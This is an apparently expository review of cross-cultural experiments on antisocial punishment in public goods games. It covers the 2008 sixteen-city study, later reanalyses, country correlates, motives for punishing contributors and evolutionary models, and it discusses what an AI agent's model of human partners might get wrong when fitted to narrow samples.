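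To find out where the difference in cooperation came from, Weber and colleagues asked each player to fill in a schedule a(x), stating how much they would give if the others gave x on average, and then to state a belief b about how much the others would give. The predicted contribution is a(b). For instance, someone who always gives 80 per cent of what others give would contribute 12 tokens if they expected others to give 15, and 6.4 if they expected 8. The schedules were similar across all four countries, and most players in each gave more when others did. The British and American students expected others to contribute more, and were also more likely to expect fines for free riding.

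For a partner model, this means that two people can want the same things but behave differently. If Weber and colleagues are right, an agent that interprets a Moroccan student's low contribution as selfishness may be mistaken. The student may be pessimistic about strangers, and might give more after seeing others give generously.

Several explanations could reconcile these results with those of 2008, when students in Istanbul punished antisocially much more than students in Nottingham or Boston. Feuds can't develop in a single round, so a difference that emerges through repeated play would not appear. This can't be the whole explanation, because contributors in the Russian experiments were fined in one-shot games. Weber and colleagues also describe their laboratory samples as small, which makes a moderate difference easier to miss. Turkish students may also have changed in 15 years, or the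 two teams may have recruited different kinds of students. The four-country experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but given its results, nobody should treat the 2008 averages as fixed properties of a nationality.

The punishment of cooperators also depends on the rules of the game. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, found in Southern Europe that antisocial punishment harmed cooperation in the standard public goods game. In a second version, the smallest contribution in the group determined what everyone received, so a high contribution was wasted unless everyone else matched it. Participants punished significantly less in this version, and the option to punish raised both contributions and earnings. The same population can therefore look hostile or orderly depending on how contributions combine.

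Alsobay and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied the rules on a much larger scale. They collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 participants in 360 versions of the game, changing 14 features such as the number of rounds and whether players could see one another's earnings. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss, so comparing results from two countries can mislead when the experiments there used different rules. Models built from these data predicted the outcomes of new experiments better than laypeople and experts did. The experiment did not compare societies, so it doesn't establish whether those predictions would hold in Athens or Muscat.

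### Replications and reanalyses

No one appears to have repeated the 2008 experiment on a similar scale, so the existing measurements of antisocial punishment across many countries are close to two decades old. *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (Otto, 2026) reviews cross-national evidence on cooperation, but the experimental work it cites dates from 2006 to 2013. Its own analysis uses ethnographic records and surveys.

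In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) replicated another well-known punishment experiment with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories. The original 2006 study examined groups that let members reward cooperators and punish defectors. The replication provides no evidence about whether the 16 pools would rank in the same order today.

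The review *Punishment* reports a meta-analysis by Balliet and Van Lange that combined experiments from 18 societies. The option to punish raised cooperation more in wealthier societies with high trust than in poorer ones with low trust, which broadly agrees with the 2008 experiment. The meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias towards studies in which punishment worked. If researchers in the United States and Western Europe had been less likely to publish failures, the earlier literature would have exaggerated how reliably punishment works there too. The 2008 experiment is less prone to this bias because it reported all 16 participant pools together, including those where punishment had no effect.

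Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2017) placed the original data in a public archive, and other researchers have reused them. The archive lists *Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) as one example. The journal labels that article a replication paper, but it analyses existing data, so it can't show whether new participants would behave the same way.

Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020), in *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment*, used the 2008 data to look for different types of player. They found that 17.7 per cent never punished. They sorted the remaining players using a finite mixture model, which assumes that players belong to a few types and estimates how common each type is and how it behaves. They identified two types, one that punished antisocially as well as fining free riders and one that fined only free riders. The first type made up 30.3 per cent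 of the remaining players. Their 2019 working paper had put it at 35.3 per cent, so the share depends somewhat on the analysis.

The published figures imply that about a quarter of all players were willing to punish antisocially. If an agent met three people drawn at random from the combined pools, there would be about a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them was willing to do so.

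## Do the differences belong to societies or to samples and settings?

If antisocial punishment reflects lasting features of a society, designers could use public statistics to estimate how common it is in a country where nobody has run the experiment. If it depends mainly on which students took part and which game they played, designers would need new experiments with the people their agent will meet. The 2008 data partly support both views.

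### Civic norms and the rule of law

Herrmann and colleagues compared the punishment in their 16 pools with two country scores. The first, norms of civic cooperation, comes from the World Values Survey, which uses the same questions with representative samples of residents in many countries. The score summarises how far people think three forms of free riding (tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging) can be justified, from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified). The countries in the experiment scored between 6.91 and 9.79, almost the full range of the 81 countries with data.

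The second score, the rule of law, combines many measures of how much people trust and obey their society's rules, including the quality of the police, the courts and contract enforcement. The scale runs from −2.5 to 2.5, and the countries in the experiment scored between −1.23 and 1.96.

Herrmann and colleagues expected people who condemn free riding to punish it harder and to leave contributors alone. They also expected less revenge where people trust the courts and the police. Their regression controlled for the round, the players' backgrounds and the contributions of everyone in the group. The table gives the change in punishment for each additional point on a country score, with standard errors in brackets.

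| Country score | Punishment of free riding | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of civic cooperation | +0.371 (0.155) | −0.740 (0.371) |
| Rule of law | +0.067 (0.110) | −0.618 (0.254) |

In countries with stronger civic norms, students punished free riders more and contributors less. The rule of law was clearly associated only with the punishment of contributors, known as antisocial punishment. The two scores have about equally strong associations with antisocial punishment. From the lowest to the highest score in the experiment, the estimated inclination to punish antisocially falls by about 2.1 for civic norms and 2.0 for the rule of law. These figures don't translate directly into deduction points, because the Tobit regression estimates an underlying inclination to punish, which can fall below zero even though the points cannot.

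Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries that rank as more collectivist on a widely used scale. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people there deal mostly with people in close-knit networks and may be more likely to see anonymous players as outsiders. If so, the cause lies partly in the society and partly in the experiment's anonymous setting, since the same students might treat people they know quite differently.

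Several other country indicators also correlated with antisocial punishment. It is hard to say which of them matters, because rich countries also tend to be democratic and law-abiding, and the experiment covered only 15 countries.

### The precision of the estimates

The regression on antisocial punishment uses 19,850 decisions, but students from the same country have the same two country scores, so each score takes at most 15 different values, and probably fewer. When civic norms are added to the analysis, the two regressions together lose 1,410 decisions. Each player made 30 (three possible targets in each of ten rounds), so the loss equals 47 players, about the size of one pool. The missing pool is most likely Muscat, because *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013), a meta-analysis that also relied on values surveys, included every other pool from the 2008 experiment.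 If Muscat is missing, the estimate for civic norms leaves out the pool with the most antisocial punishment.

The standard errors allow for the fact that decisions within one group of four influence each other, but they treat the groups in a country as independent. If those groups share something that the country scores don't capture, the errors are too small. As a rough correction, one can multiply them by

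√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of groups per country, here about 17, and ρ is the remaining correlation between groups from the same country. Nobody has published ρ for this regression. With an invented value of only 0.05, the errors grow by about a third. The coefficient for civic norms would then be 1.5 times its standard error, and the one for the rule of law 1.8 times. With so few countries, a coefficient should be about 2.2 times its error to count as significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The civic norms coefficient, at 2.0, misses that mark even if ρ is zero.

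The associations are stronger when each score enters the regression without the other. The coefficients are then −1.093 for civic norms and −0.641 for the rule of law. These are 3.4 and 2.9 times their standard errors before the correction, and about 2.5 and 2.2 times after it. Antisocial punishment is therefore fairly likely to be harsher in countries with weak civic norms and weak legal institutions, but it is much less certain that each has a separate association with it. Rerunning the regression on the public data with standard errors clustered by country could check this.

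### Six cultural areas

Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni (2010), in *Culture and cooperation*, used the same data but sorted the 16 pools into six cultural areas, based on earlier research on people's values. They asked whether pools in the same area behaved more alike than pools in different areas. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Cultural area | Pools | Without punishment | With punishment |
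|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Europe | Copenhagen, Bonn, Zurich, St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.4 |
| English-speaking | Boston, Nottingham, Melbourne | 7.3 | 15.9 |
| Confucian | Seoul, Chengdu | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Orthodox/ex-Communist | Minsk, Dnipropetrovsk, Samara | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Arabic-speaking | Riyadh, Muscat | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Southern Europe | Athens, Istanbul | 5.8 | 6.5 |

Antisocial punishment differed sharply between the areas, with a test statistic of 82.5, when chance alone would give about 5. For the punishment of free riding, the statistic was 11.2, which was barely significant. Within the areas, pools differed significantly in only one of the 12 tests (one for each kind of punishment in each area).

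The similarity within areas is less certain than this suggests. Athens and Istanbul together supplied 27 groups, and Riyadh and Muscat 25, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference. The areas are also open to dispute. Gächter and colleagues grouped most countries using a map of values that did not include Greece. They paired Greece with Turkey because, on another scale, Turkey was the third closest to it of 71 countries.

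Gächter and colleagues then split the variation in contributions into its sources. They did this for contributions only, so the figures do not show how much of the variation in punishment lies between areas.

| Source of variation in contributions | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural areas | 3.9% | 21.3% |
| Groups within an area | 29.3% | 35.4% |
| Individuals within a group | 16.0% | 12.7% |
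| Rounds | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Unexplained | 43.4% | 28.9% |

With punishment, cultural area accounted for about a fifth of the variation in contributions, more than five times its share without punishment. Random contributions would give cultural area a share of less than a tenth of a per cent, so the result isn't an artefact of the method.

The analysis has no separate level for pools, so a difference between Boston and Melbourne counts as a difference between groups. Differences between pools in the same area account for about 2 per cent of the variation in the condition with punishment, according to a rough calculation from the pools' averages and sizes. That leaves about 33 per cent between groups in the same pool. In this experiment, a student's group therefore mattered more than the part of the world the student came from. Early events can set a pattern that a group keeps for the remaining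 rounds, and two groups at the same university can end up behaving very differently.

In the 2008 experiment, culture is the largest source of differences between the pools' average contributions, but it explains a much smaller part of the variation among individual players. Otto (2026) describes the variation in cross-national cooperation experiments as "predominantly explained by cultural background", which is too strong for contributions in that experiment.

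### Students and other residents

The 2008 experiment sampled students from a single city in every country except Switzerland. Recruiting such similar students made the pools comparable, but they poorly represent each country's general population. In Switzerland, students in Zurich and St. Gallen gave nearly the same amount when punishment was possible, 16.2 and 16.7 tokens. This suggests that the choice of city mattered little, at least in one small country, but both pools consisted of students.

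*Norms of Punishment* (Bortolotti, Casari and Pancotto, 2015) compared students with the general population from the same geographical and cultural background. Without punishment, the students cooperated less than the general population. The option to punish raised cooperation only among the students, who then cooperated more than the general population. A designer with data only from the students would have expected punishment to raise cooperation in the general population too.

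This also complicates the link with civic norms and the rule of law, because the scores for both describe a country's average resident, while the punishment came from undergraduates. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the students grew up with their society's norms and know how well its laws work. That is plausible, but the experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues shows that people with the same background can still react to punishment differently.

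### Trust and the effect of punishment

In a meta-analysis of 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 countries, Balliet and Van Lange found that the option to punish raised cooperation more in countries where people trust one another.

Before the analysis, there were reasons to expect either this result or its opposite. People in a low-trust society may contribute only under threat, while most people in a high-trust society would contribute anyway, so fines would add little there. But a fine costs the punisher and benefits the whole group, so everyone is tempted to leave the punishing to somebody else, and people in a high-trust society may be able to count on others to help enforce the norm. A free rider there may also feel guilty when fined and give more, while one in a low-trust society may get angry and punish the contributors.

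The results favoured the second argument. Balliet and Van Lange measured the effect of punishment as d, the difference between average cooperation with and without it, divided by the standard deviation. Across all studies d was 0.77, or 0.57 after a correction for studies that researchers had probably left unpublished. Trust, measured by the share of people who say that most others can be trusted, explained 11 per cent of the variation in d on its own, and the association remained after controls for game design, national wealth, democracy, inequality and other factors.

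The meta-analysis doesn't show why trust matters. Balliet and Van Lange didn't measure guilt, anger, or whom the players punished, so antisocial punishment is only a possible explanation. Their results also overlap heavily with those of Herrmann and colleagues, whose experiment is the only source for ten of the 18 countries.

Some countries fit the pattern badly. Saudi Arabia had the third-highest trust score, but punishment had no positive effect there (d = −0.15). Trust was about equally common in the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Ukraine, yet the effect was 0.81 in the United States, 0.70 in the United Kingdom, and close to zero in Russia and Ukraine. Turkey is an exception for civic norms. In the figures Balliet and Van Lange compiled, its residents condemned cheating more strongly than those of any other country, but Istanbul had the sixth-highest antisocial punishment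 of the 16 pools in 2008.

The Russian figure also shows how much the setting matters. Six of the seven Russian results come from one-shot games, whereas most of the Swiss ones come from games with many rounds. Two experiments allow a fairer comparison because each used the same game in both countries. An earlier experiment by Gächter and Herrmann had students play a one-shot game, and the 2008 experiment used a ten-round game.

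| Game | Effect of punishment in Switzerland (d) | Effect of punishment in Russia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, two student pools per country | 0.31 and 0.30 | −0.05 and −0.08 |
| Ten rounds in fixed groups | 1.87 and 1.21 | 0.39 |

Punishment worked better in Switzerland than in Russia in both games, so the design can't account for the whole difference. But the size of the gap between Russian and Swiss students depended on the game. It was about 0.4 in the one-shot game and at least 0.8 over ten rounds.

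### The WEIRD label and cultural distance

In this evidence, the differences do not separate the West from everyone else. Greece was richer per head than South Korea in the figures that Balliet and Van Lange used, and almost as democratic as Switzerland, yet players in Athens contributed the least of all 16 pools when they could punish. Players in Seoul contributed about as much as those in Bonn and Melbourne, though Seoul had more antisocial punishment than any English-speaking or Protestant European pool. Chengdu resembled the Western pools in both contributions and antisocial punishment. On these figures, a partner model fitted in Boston would probably predict the behavior of students in Chengdu better than that of students in Athens.

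The WEIRD label is a useful warning about where research participants come from, but it helps much less in predicting where a model will fail. It groups China, Oman and Russia together as non-WEIRD, as if they all differed from the United States in the same way and by the same amount.

Muthukrishna and colleagues offered an alternative in 2020, a measure of the cultural distance between any two countries. According to *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), it uses answers to more than 100 World Values Survey questions on matters such as family, religion and politics. For each pair of countries, it gives the share of the total variation in answers that lies between the countries rather than among people within them.

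Suppose that 70 per cent of people in one country and 30 per cent in another agree with a statement, and that the two samples are the same size. The variance within each country is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In the combined sample, where half agree, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the variance between the countries, and it makes up 16 per cent of the total. If the figures were 55 and 45 per cent, the between-country share would be 1 per cent.

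Such a measure can be taken from any country, so a designer whose data come from Seoul can measure distances from South Korea instead of the United States. A large distance is a reason to distrust a model, but it doesn't indicate whether the new partners will punish contributors more than the old ones, less, or about the same. Morocco and Turkey are among the countries furthest from the United States and the United Kingdom by this measure, yet Weber and colleagues found little difference in antisocial punishment between students in the four countries.

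### A representative experiment in 125 countries

Andre and colleagues avoided the problem of student samples by adding a cooperation game to the Gallup World Poll, an international survey of people aged 15 and over. The game paired each participant with a stranger from the same country. In the American version, participants could take 100 dollars, or take 70 dollars and trigger a 400-dollar donation to fight global warming if their partner also chose the smaller sum. In 114 countries the choice could lead to real payments, because the researchers would draw one country at random and carry out the decisions of a tenth of its participants. In the other 11 countries the choice was hypothetical.

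The working paper covers 50,339 people, of whom 69 per cent cooperated after weighting for population. The share ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to over 90 per cent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. *Homo cooperans* (2026), by the same four researchers, covers 101,123 people from the 125 countries, and again about two thirds cooperated. People everywhere tended to underestimate how many others would cooperate. Half of the participants received some information before they decided, which reduced this error and raised cooperation. Because the researchers assigned the information at random, the result is good evidence that what people expect of others affects what they do.

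These data strengthen the case for societal differences in cooperation. In samples that represent whole populations, the variation between countries was four times as large as chance would produce. Cooperation was higher where the rule of law was stronger. Countries further apart in culture also differed more in cooperation, by an extra 4.2 percentage points for each standard deviation of cultural distance. Andre and colleagues clustered the standard errors by country for this estimate.

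They also compared their results with the 2008 experiment in the 13 countries they could match. Countries that cooperated more in the survey tended to cooperate more in the earlier experiment, but the association was too imprecise to be significant. It became significant when they used only younger, better-educated participants, who more closely resemble students. With 13 countries, this is modest evidence that the student pools partly reflected their societies.

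By contrast, a meta-analysis of more than 1,500 cooperation studies by Spadaro and colleagues (2022) found no significant differences between societies, and its country estimates did not correlate with those of Andre and colleagues. Andre and colleagues suspect that this is because the older studies used a mixture of game designs. Spadaro and colleagues had to correct for these differences statistically, whereas the survey used the same game everywhere. The disagreement also suggests that comparisons between countries depend heavily on keeping the rules constant.

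The survey game had no punishment stage. The replication instructions by Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2026) confirm that participants made one choice and then estimated how many others would cooperate. They never learned what their partner had chosen and could not reduce anyone's earnings. The working paper reports that cooperation was higher in countries with more altruistic punishment, but the punishment measure comes from a different survey and concerns punishing people who break norms.

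The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about antisocial punishment in any of the 125 countries. Its cooperation rates are a doubtful substitute, because how much the 2008 participant pools contributed without punishment was a poor predictor of how much they contributed with it. Adding fines to such a survey would also be difficult. Andre and colleagues first tried letting people choose how much to contribute, but dropped that version because participants in some of the six test countries found it hard to understand.

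## Why do people punish those who contribute?

A designer who knows how common antisocial punishment is in a country still needs to know what causes it. An agent that never fines anyone gives its partners no reason for revenge, and one that contributes no more than they do should provoke little resentment. But an agent can do much less about a partner who distrusts all strangers.

Herrmann and colleagues discuss six possible motives, and a person may have more than one. The table shows what follows from each.

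| Motive | Likely targets | When | Would it affect someone who has never fined anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Whoever the punisher blames for an earlier fine | Only after a fine | Only by mistake |
| Wish to earn more than others | Anyone who loses more than the fine costs | Any round | Yes |
| Resentment of generous people | The highest contributors | Any round | Yes |
| Pressure to conform | Anyone far above or below the group's usual contribution | Once the usual contribution is clear | Yes |
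| Distrust of outsiders | Strangers, whatever they give | From the first round | Yes |
| Pushing others to give more | People who still have tokens left to give | Any round but the last | Yes |

### Revenge in the 2008 experiment

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely explanation in most of their 16 participant pools. They tested whether players who had received more deduction points in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, controlling for what the punisher and the target had contributed. The increase was highly significant when all pools were analysed together. When each pool was analysed separately, the increase was significant at the 1 per cent level in seven and weakly significant in two. The estimates for the other seven pools were not significant; six were positive and one was negative.

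Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. If earlier fines made no difference, each estimate would be as likely to be negative as positive, and 15 or more of the 16 estimates would be positive in only about one in 3,900 experiments. Seven pools had no significant result, but each pool had only about 70 players, so revenge may have occurred there too.

The test has a weakness. A quarrelsome player may both fine people in every round and attract fines. The fines this player receives would then predict the fines they give in the next round, even if they would have fined just as many people without being fined. Controlling for contributions doesn't rule this out.

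Because the fines were anonymous, revenge in this experiment also involved guesswork. At Boston's average rates, Dan, who gave 6 tokens in the earlier example, could expect 2.74 deduction points from Ana, who gave 20, and 0.96 each from Ben and Chloe, who gave 14. About 59 per cent of the points would come from Ana, so if he blames her for every point, he will often be wrong. Rand and Nowak (2011) add in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* that the experiment shuffled identities between rounds, so Dan couldn't be sure that the person who gave 20 tokens in the second round had also done so in the first.

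*Homo homini lupus* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013), a review of research on antisocial punishment, calls this blind revenge. An agent therefore can't protect itself completely by never fining anyone, because if it contributes a lot, low contributors may blame it for fines that someone else imposed.

### Games with counter-punishment

Sylwester and colleagues describe three experiments that remove the guesswork by letting players fine each other a second time after learning something about who fined whom.

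In the experiment by Nikiforakis (2008), players could use the second stage only to fine people who had just fined them. Antisocial punishment was about as common as in the standard game, but the punishment of free riders fell sharply, and so did cooperation. Fear of retaliation seems to have deterred people from fining free riders but not from fining contributors. Players fined after giving generously were also more likely to retaliate than players fined for giving little.

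Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) varied what players knew before the second stage. Contributions fell when players learned who had fined them, whether or not they also learned about everyone else's fines. When players learned only how the others had been fined, contributions stayed about the same as in a game without the second stage. The opportunity for targeted revenge, rather than the second stage itself, therefore appears to have lowered contributions.

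Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2006) told players only how much punishment had gone to people who contributed above, below or at the group average. In this case, the second stage did not significantly change contributions.

An agent that fines free riders should therefore expect more retaliation if its partners can identify it as the punisher. A partner model fitted to anonymous games would not predict this extra retaliation, even if all the players came from the same country as the agent's partners.

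### Fines that cannot be retaliation

To exclude retaliation, Rand and Nowak reanalysed the first-round decisions from the 2008 experiment. They compared how often players fined people who gave less than they did with how often they fined people who gave at least as much. The table shows some of their results, converted into odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the odds of a fine were the same for both groups, and a ratio below 1 means the odds were lower for people who gave at least as much.

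| Pool | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.02 | < 0.001 |
| Athens | 0.21 | 0.004 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 0.52 | 0.064 |
| Riyadh | 0.52 | 0.080 |
| Samara | 0.63 | 0.082 |
| Minsk | 1.09 | 0.835 |
| Muscat | 1.46 | 0.353 |

Rand and Nowak conclude that antisocial punishment was as common as the punishment of free riders in the last five pools, because the differences there were not significant. That is a fair reading for Minsk and Muscat. In the other three, the estimated odds of being punished were clearly lower for contributors, and the p-values narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent level. Even so, players in several cities fined contributors before they had anything to avenge. Some low contributors may have expected a fine and retaliated in advance.

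Rand and Nowak also ran a one-round game with 196 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each player had 40 cents to keep or contribute, and stated how much they would spend to punish someone at each of five contribution levels. They could spend 0, 4 or 8 cents, and the target lost three times that amount. On average, players chose to spend about 2.5 cents punishing someone who gave nothing and 1.4 cents punishing someone who gave everything.

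In a single round, a full contributor has not fined anyone before and cannot contribute more, so neither revenge for an earlier fine nor a wish to raise their contribution can explain the 1.4 cents. Some of it may reflect careless answers, although participants first had to answer two comprehension questions. Just over half of the participants lived in the United States, and they did not fine equal or higher contributors significantly less than the others did.

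### Earning more than others

Each deduction point improves the punisher's position relative to the target by two tokens. If Dan spends two tokens to fine Ana, his lead over her grows from 14 tokens to 18.

But his lead over Ben and Chloe shrinks from 8 tokens to 6, and his lead over the average of the other three players stays at 10. At these prices, in a group of four, fining improves a player's standing against the person fined but not against the average of the others. Players who neither fine nor receive fines gain the most.

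People may also compete either to catch up or to get further ahead, and these motives lead them to punish different people. Someone who wants to catch up will fine people who earn more. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* therefore predicts that players with below-average profits will punish more and that those with above-average profits will receive more punishment. Before fines, contributors earn less than free riders in the same round, so wanting to catch up is mainly a reason to punish free riding. Dan already earns the most, so he has a competitive reason to fine Ana only if he wants to get further ahead.

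Many people seem to want to come out ahead of others. Sylwester and colleagues describe an experiment by Houser and Xiao (2010) in which one player divided money and the other could pay one dollar to deduct any amount from the divider. Two thirds of those who punished took more than they needed to make the two payoffs equal, which an aversion to inequality can't explain.

If competition is the motive, antisocial punishment should also disappear when a fine costs the punisher as much as the target. It did in a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), but not in Egas and Riedl's (2008) experiment with Dutch speakers. There, antisocial punishment made up 28 per cent of all punishment acts when the target lost three times what the punisher paid, 22.3 and 18.5 per cent in two conditions where both lost the same amount, and 13 per cent when the punisher lost three times as much as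 the target. Competition may explain the decline, but it can't explain why people would pay three tokens to take one from a contributor.

In Muscat, Athens, Samara and Riyadh, more than half the players in the 2008 experiment punished both free riders and contributors at some point in the ten rounds. Sylwester and colleagues take this as a sign of competition, since a competitive player gains on anyone they fine. They argue that antisocial punishment is a form of aggression that can win status, especially where rank matters greatly in people's lives. But fines in the experiment were anonymous and could not win status, so this explanation requires people to bring habits from daily life into the laboratory.

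The review *Punishment* also concludes that people often punish to equalise or improve their relative payoffs rather than to take revenge. An agent can't remove a partner's wish to be ahead, but the information players see may affect how much they punish. Nikiforakis (2010) found that players punished much more when they could see each other's earnings as well as their contributions.

### Resentment and conformity

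Generous people can make others look bad. According to the review *No good deed goes unpunished*, people often refuse offers of help, dislike those who offer it and may find very generous people unattractive. Sylwester and colleagues cite a study by Parks and Stone (2010) in which American participants voted to expel both the most selfish members of their group and those who gave a great deal but used little of the shared good. The suggested reason was that the others didn't want to live up to such a high standard. Antisocial punishment was rarest in Boston in the 2008 experiment, so Americans may feel this resentment without often paying to act on it.

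In most pools, Herrmann and colleagues found that the more a target had given, the less antisocial punishment they received. If resentment were the main motive, the highest contributors should have received the most. Using the same data, Bryson, Mitchell and colleagues (2014) report in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that groups with a member who gave everything had less antisocial punishment, while a member who gave nothing made no difference. They suggest that giving everything signals trust. But full contributors were not randomly assigned to groups, so these groups may have been friendlier from the start. On this evidence, an agent that gives less to avoid resentment may gain nothing by it and might even be fined more.

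If people instead punish others for not conforming, a contribution of 20 tokens should attract fines in a group that usually gives 5, but not in a group where everyone gives 20. The prisoner's dilemma experiment discussed earlier found more antisocial punishment when most players cooperated, even though cooperators were then in the majority. The paper's title, *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, rejects the conformity explanation, though conformity could still matter in larger groups that stay together for ten rounds.

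### Strangers as outsiders

Players who see the others as outsiders may interpret a large contribution as a show of dominance, or may not care about the group's success. Bryson and colleagues favour this explanation and suggest that people in different societies make different assumptions about strangers. The 2008 experiment can't test it directly, because every group was made up of strangers and the experimenters didn't vary who belonged with whom.

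Sylwester and colleagues summarise several experiments on group membership and antisocial punishment. In Papua New Guinea, Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) had an observer watch one person divide money with another. Antisocial punishment was most common when the observer and the recipient came from one social group and the divider from another. Goette and colleagues (2010) studied platoons in the Swiss army and found that membership of a different platoon did not by itself affect antisocial punishment. When the platoons competed, participants directed most of their fines at members of the other platoon, both cooperators and free riders. A Japanese experiment found hardly any antisocial punishment and no effect of group membership on it.

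Being an outsider therefore seems to matter most when the groups are rivals. An agent will be a stranger at the first meeting, but its designers can avoid presenting the task as a contest.

### Pushing contributors to give more

People may fine a contributor to make them give even more. Two findings from the 2008 data fit this motive. People who gave more, and so had fewer tokens left to give, received less antisocial punishment in most pools. Bryson and colleagues also report that the lowest contributor sometimes fined the second-lowest, apparently to keep free riding while the other person gave more.

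Sylwester and colleagues conclude that antisocial punishers want to reduce the target's earnings, not to influence later contributions. If punishers only wanted to change someone's behaviour, a reprimand might do just as well. Masclet and colleagues (2003) let players express disapproval at no financial cost to anyone, and players used it against free riders but not against contributors. With real fines, they punished both. Ones and Putterman (2007) also found that antisocial punishers continued into the final rounds, when there was little or no future behaviour left to influence.

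The tactic isn't reliable. In the 2008 experiment, nearly 80 per cent of players who weren't fined kept their contribution the same in the next round. Only about 40 per cent of those who received antisocial punishment did, and the rest were about as likely to give less as to give more.

### How antisocial punishment could evolve

Researchers use evolutionary models to study how a behaviour could spread through a population, whatever the people who practise it feel. Many earlier models allowed only cooperators to punish, which ruled out antisocial punishment. Sylwester and colleagues report that when Rand, Armao and colleagues (2010) dropped this restriction, cooperation collapsed and antisocial punishment became the dominant strategy.

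Rand and Nowak extended this work to a game that players can decline to join. Groups of five, drawn at random from a population of 100, play a single round. A cooperator pays 1 unit into a common fund, which the model multiplies by a factor r between 1 and 5 and divides equally among the participants. A defector pays nothing but receives a share. A loner stays out and receives a fixed income, which is more than each participant would earn if all defected but less than each would earn if all cooperated.

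Afterwards, each player can pay to fine cooperators, defectors, loners or any combination of them. That makes 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies. Higher-earning strategies spread, and new ones occasionally appear at random.

Without punishment, the population cycles between strategies. Defectors earn more than cooperators and replace them. Once everyone defects, the fund is empty and loners do better. Once nearly everyone is a loner, cooperation becomes profitable again. Across 100,000 random combinations of r, the loner's income and the costs of punishment, cooperators made up 34 per cent of the population on average. This rose to 87 per cent when only cooperators could punish and they could punish only defectors. It fell back to 34 per cent when all 24 strategies were available.

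The advantage disappears because every type can use fines to defend itself. Fines from loners stop cooperators from taking over, and fines from defectors stop loners. Most antisocial punishment in the model therefore comes from loners. Rand and Nowak predicted that people who decline an optional game would punish contributors more when they have to play.

Before the game with fines, Rand and Nowak offered their 196 participants an optional version, and a quarter took a fixed 50 cents instead of playing. Those people later spent about 2.4 cents fining someone who gave as much as they did or more, compared with 1.2 cents for the rest. This fits the prediction, but people may also have stayed out because they distrusted strangers, and Rand and Nowak accept that other explanations are possible.

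The model depends on the option to stay out. Rand and Nowak also tried removing that option, which makes the game more like the usual laboratory version. Defectors who punish cooperators were then always the most common type, and cooperation never did better than defection. This version can't account for the high contributions in Boston. Rand and Nowak reply that people's instincts developed in situations unlike the experiment, which is plausible but makes the model harder to test.

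Other modellers dispute that antisocial punishment can sustain itself. The target's other competitors benefit from the fine without giving up anything to impose it, so they should do better than the punisher. In simulations described by Bryson and colleagues, antisocial punishment was advantageous only if it brought the punisher some direct benefit, such as status or the target's resources. Even then, it won only when groups broke up every generation. When groups stayed together for 30 generations, cooperators who punished free riders won.

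*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) makes a similar argument using a model in which players on a grid copy more successful neighbours. Punishing lowers a player's own payoff, so defectors who don't punish outcompete those who do, and the punishment of free riders can become effective again. For the optional game, however, the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reaches the same conclusion as Rand and Nowak, that cooperation is about as likely with antisocial punishment as with no punishment.

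Reputation may matter more than any of these details. Sylwester and colleagues cite two sets of simulations from 2012, by García and Traulsen and by Hilbe and Traulsen, in which players could acquire a reputation and only the punishment of free riders survived. These models did not let players benefit from a reputation for fining cooperators, though such a reputation might frighten others into leaving them alone. When Sylwester and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had compared the effects of reputation on punishment across cultures.

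## What would a model trained on a narrow sample get wrong elsewhere?

A partner model can miss the punishment of contributors because its form cannot express that behaviour, whatever data the designer fits it to. A model that can express the behaviour may still miss it if the people in the training data hardly ever punish contributors. More varied data can fix only the second problem.

### A theory that leaves the behaviour out

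A designer with little data might choose a theory with only two numbers to estimate. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, propose one called inequity aversion, in which people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. In a group of four, a player's utility is

U = x − (a/3) × E − (b/3) × L.

The player's own earnings are x. E is the total amount by which richer players are ahead of the player, and L is the total amount by which the player is ahead of poorer ones. The envy weight a measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and the guilt weight b measures how much they dislike being ahead. In a two-player game, someone with a = 1 would give up one dollar to take two from a richer opponent. Someone with b = 0.5 would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer opponent.

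Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0 and no larger than a, which rules out people who enjoy being ahead. They believe such people exist, but argue that these people have virtually no effect on the outcome of the experiments the theory was meant to explain. Those experiments included public goods games without punishment, which had 1,042 participants, all in the United States and five Western European countries. In the game with punishment that they discuss, cooperators imposed the vast majority of fines, and they imposed them on defectors. A narrow sample can therefore affect which behaviours a theory allows, as well as the weights a designer later estimates.

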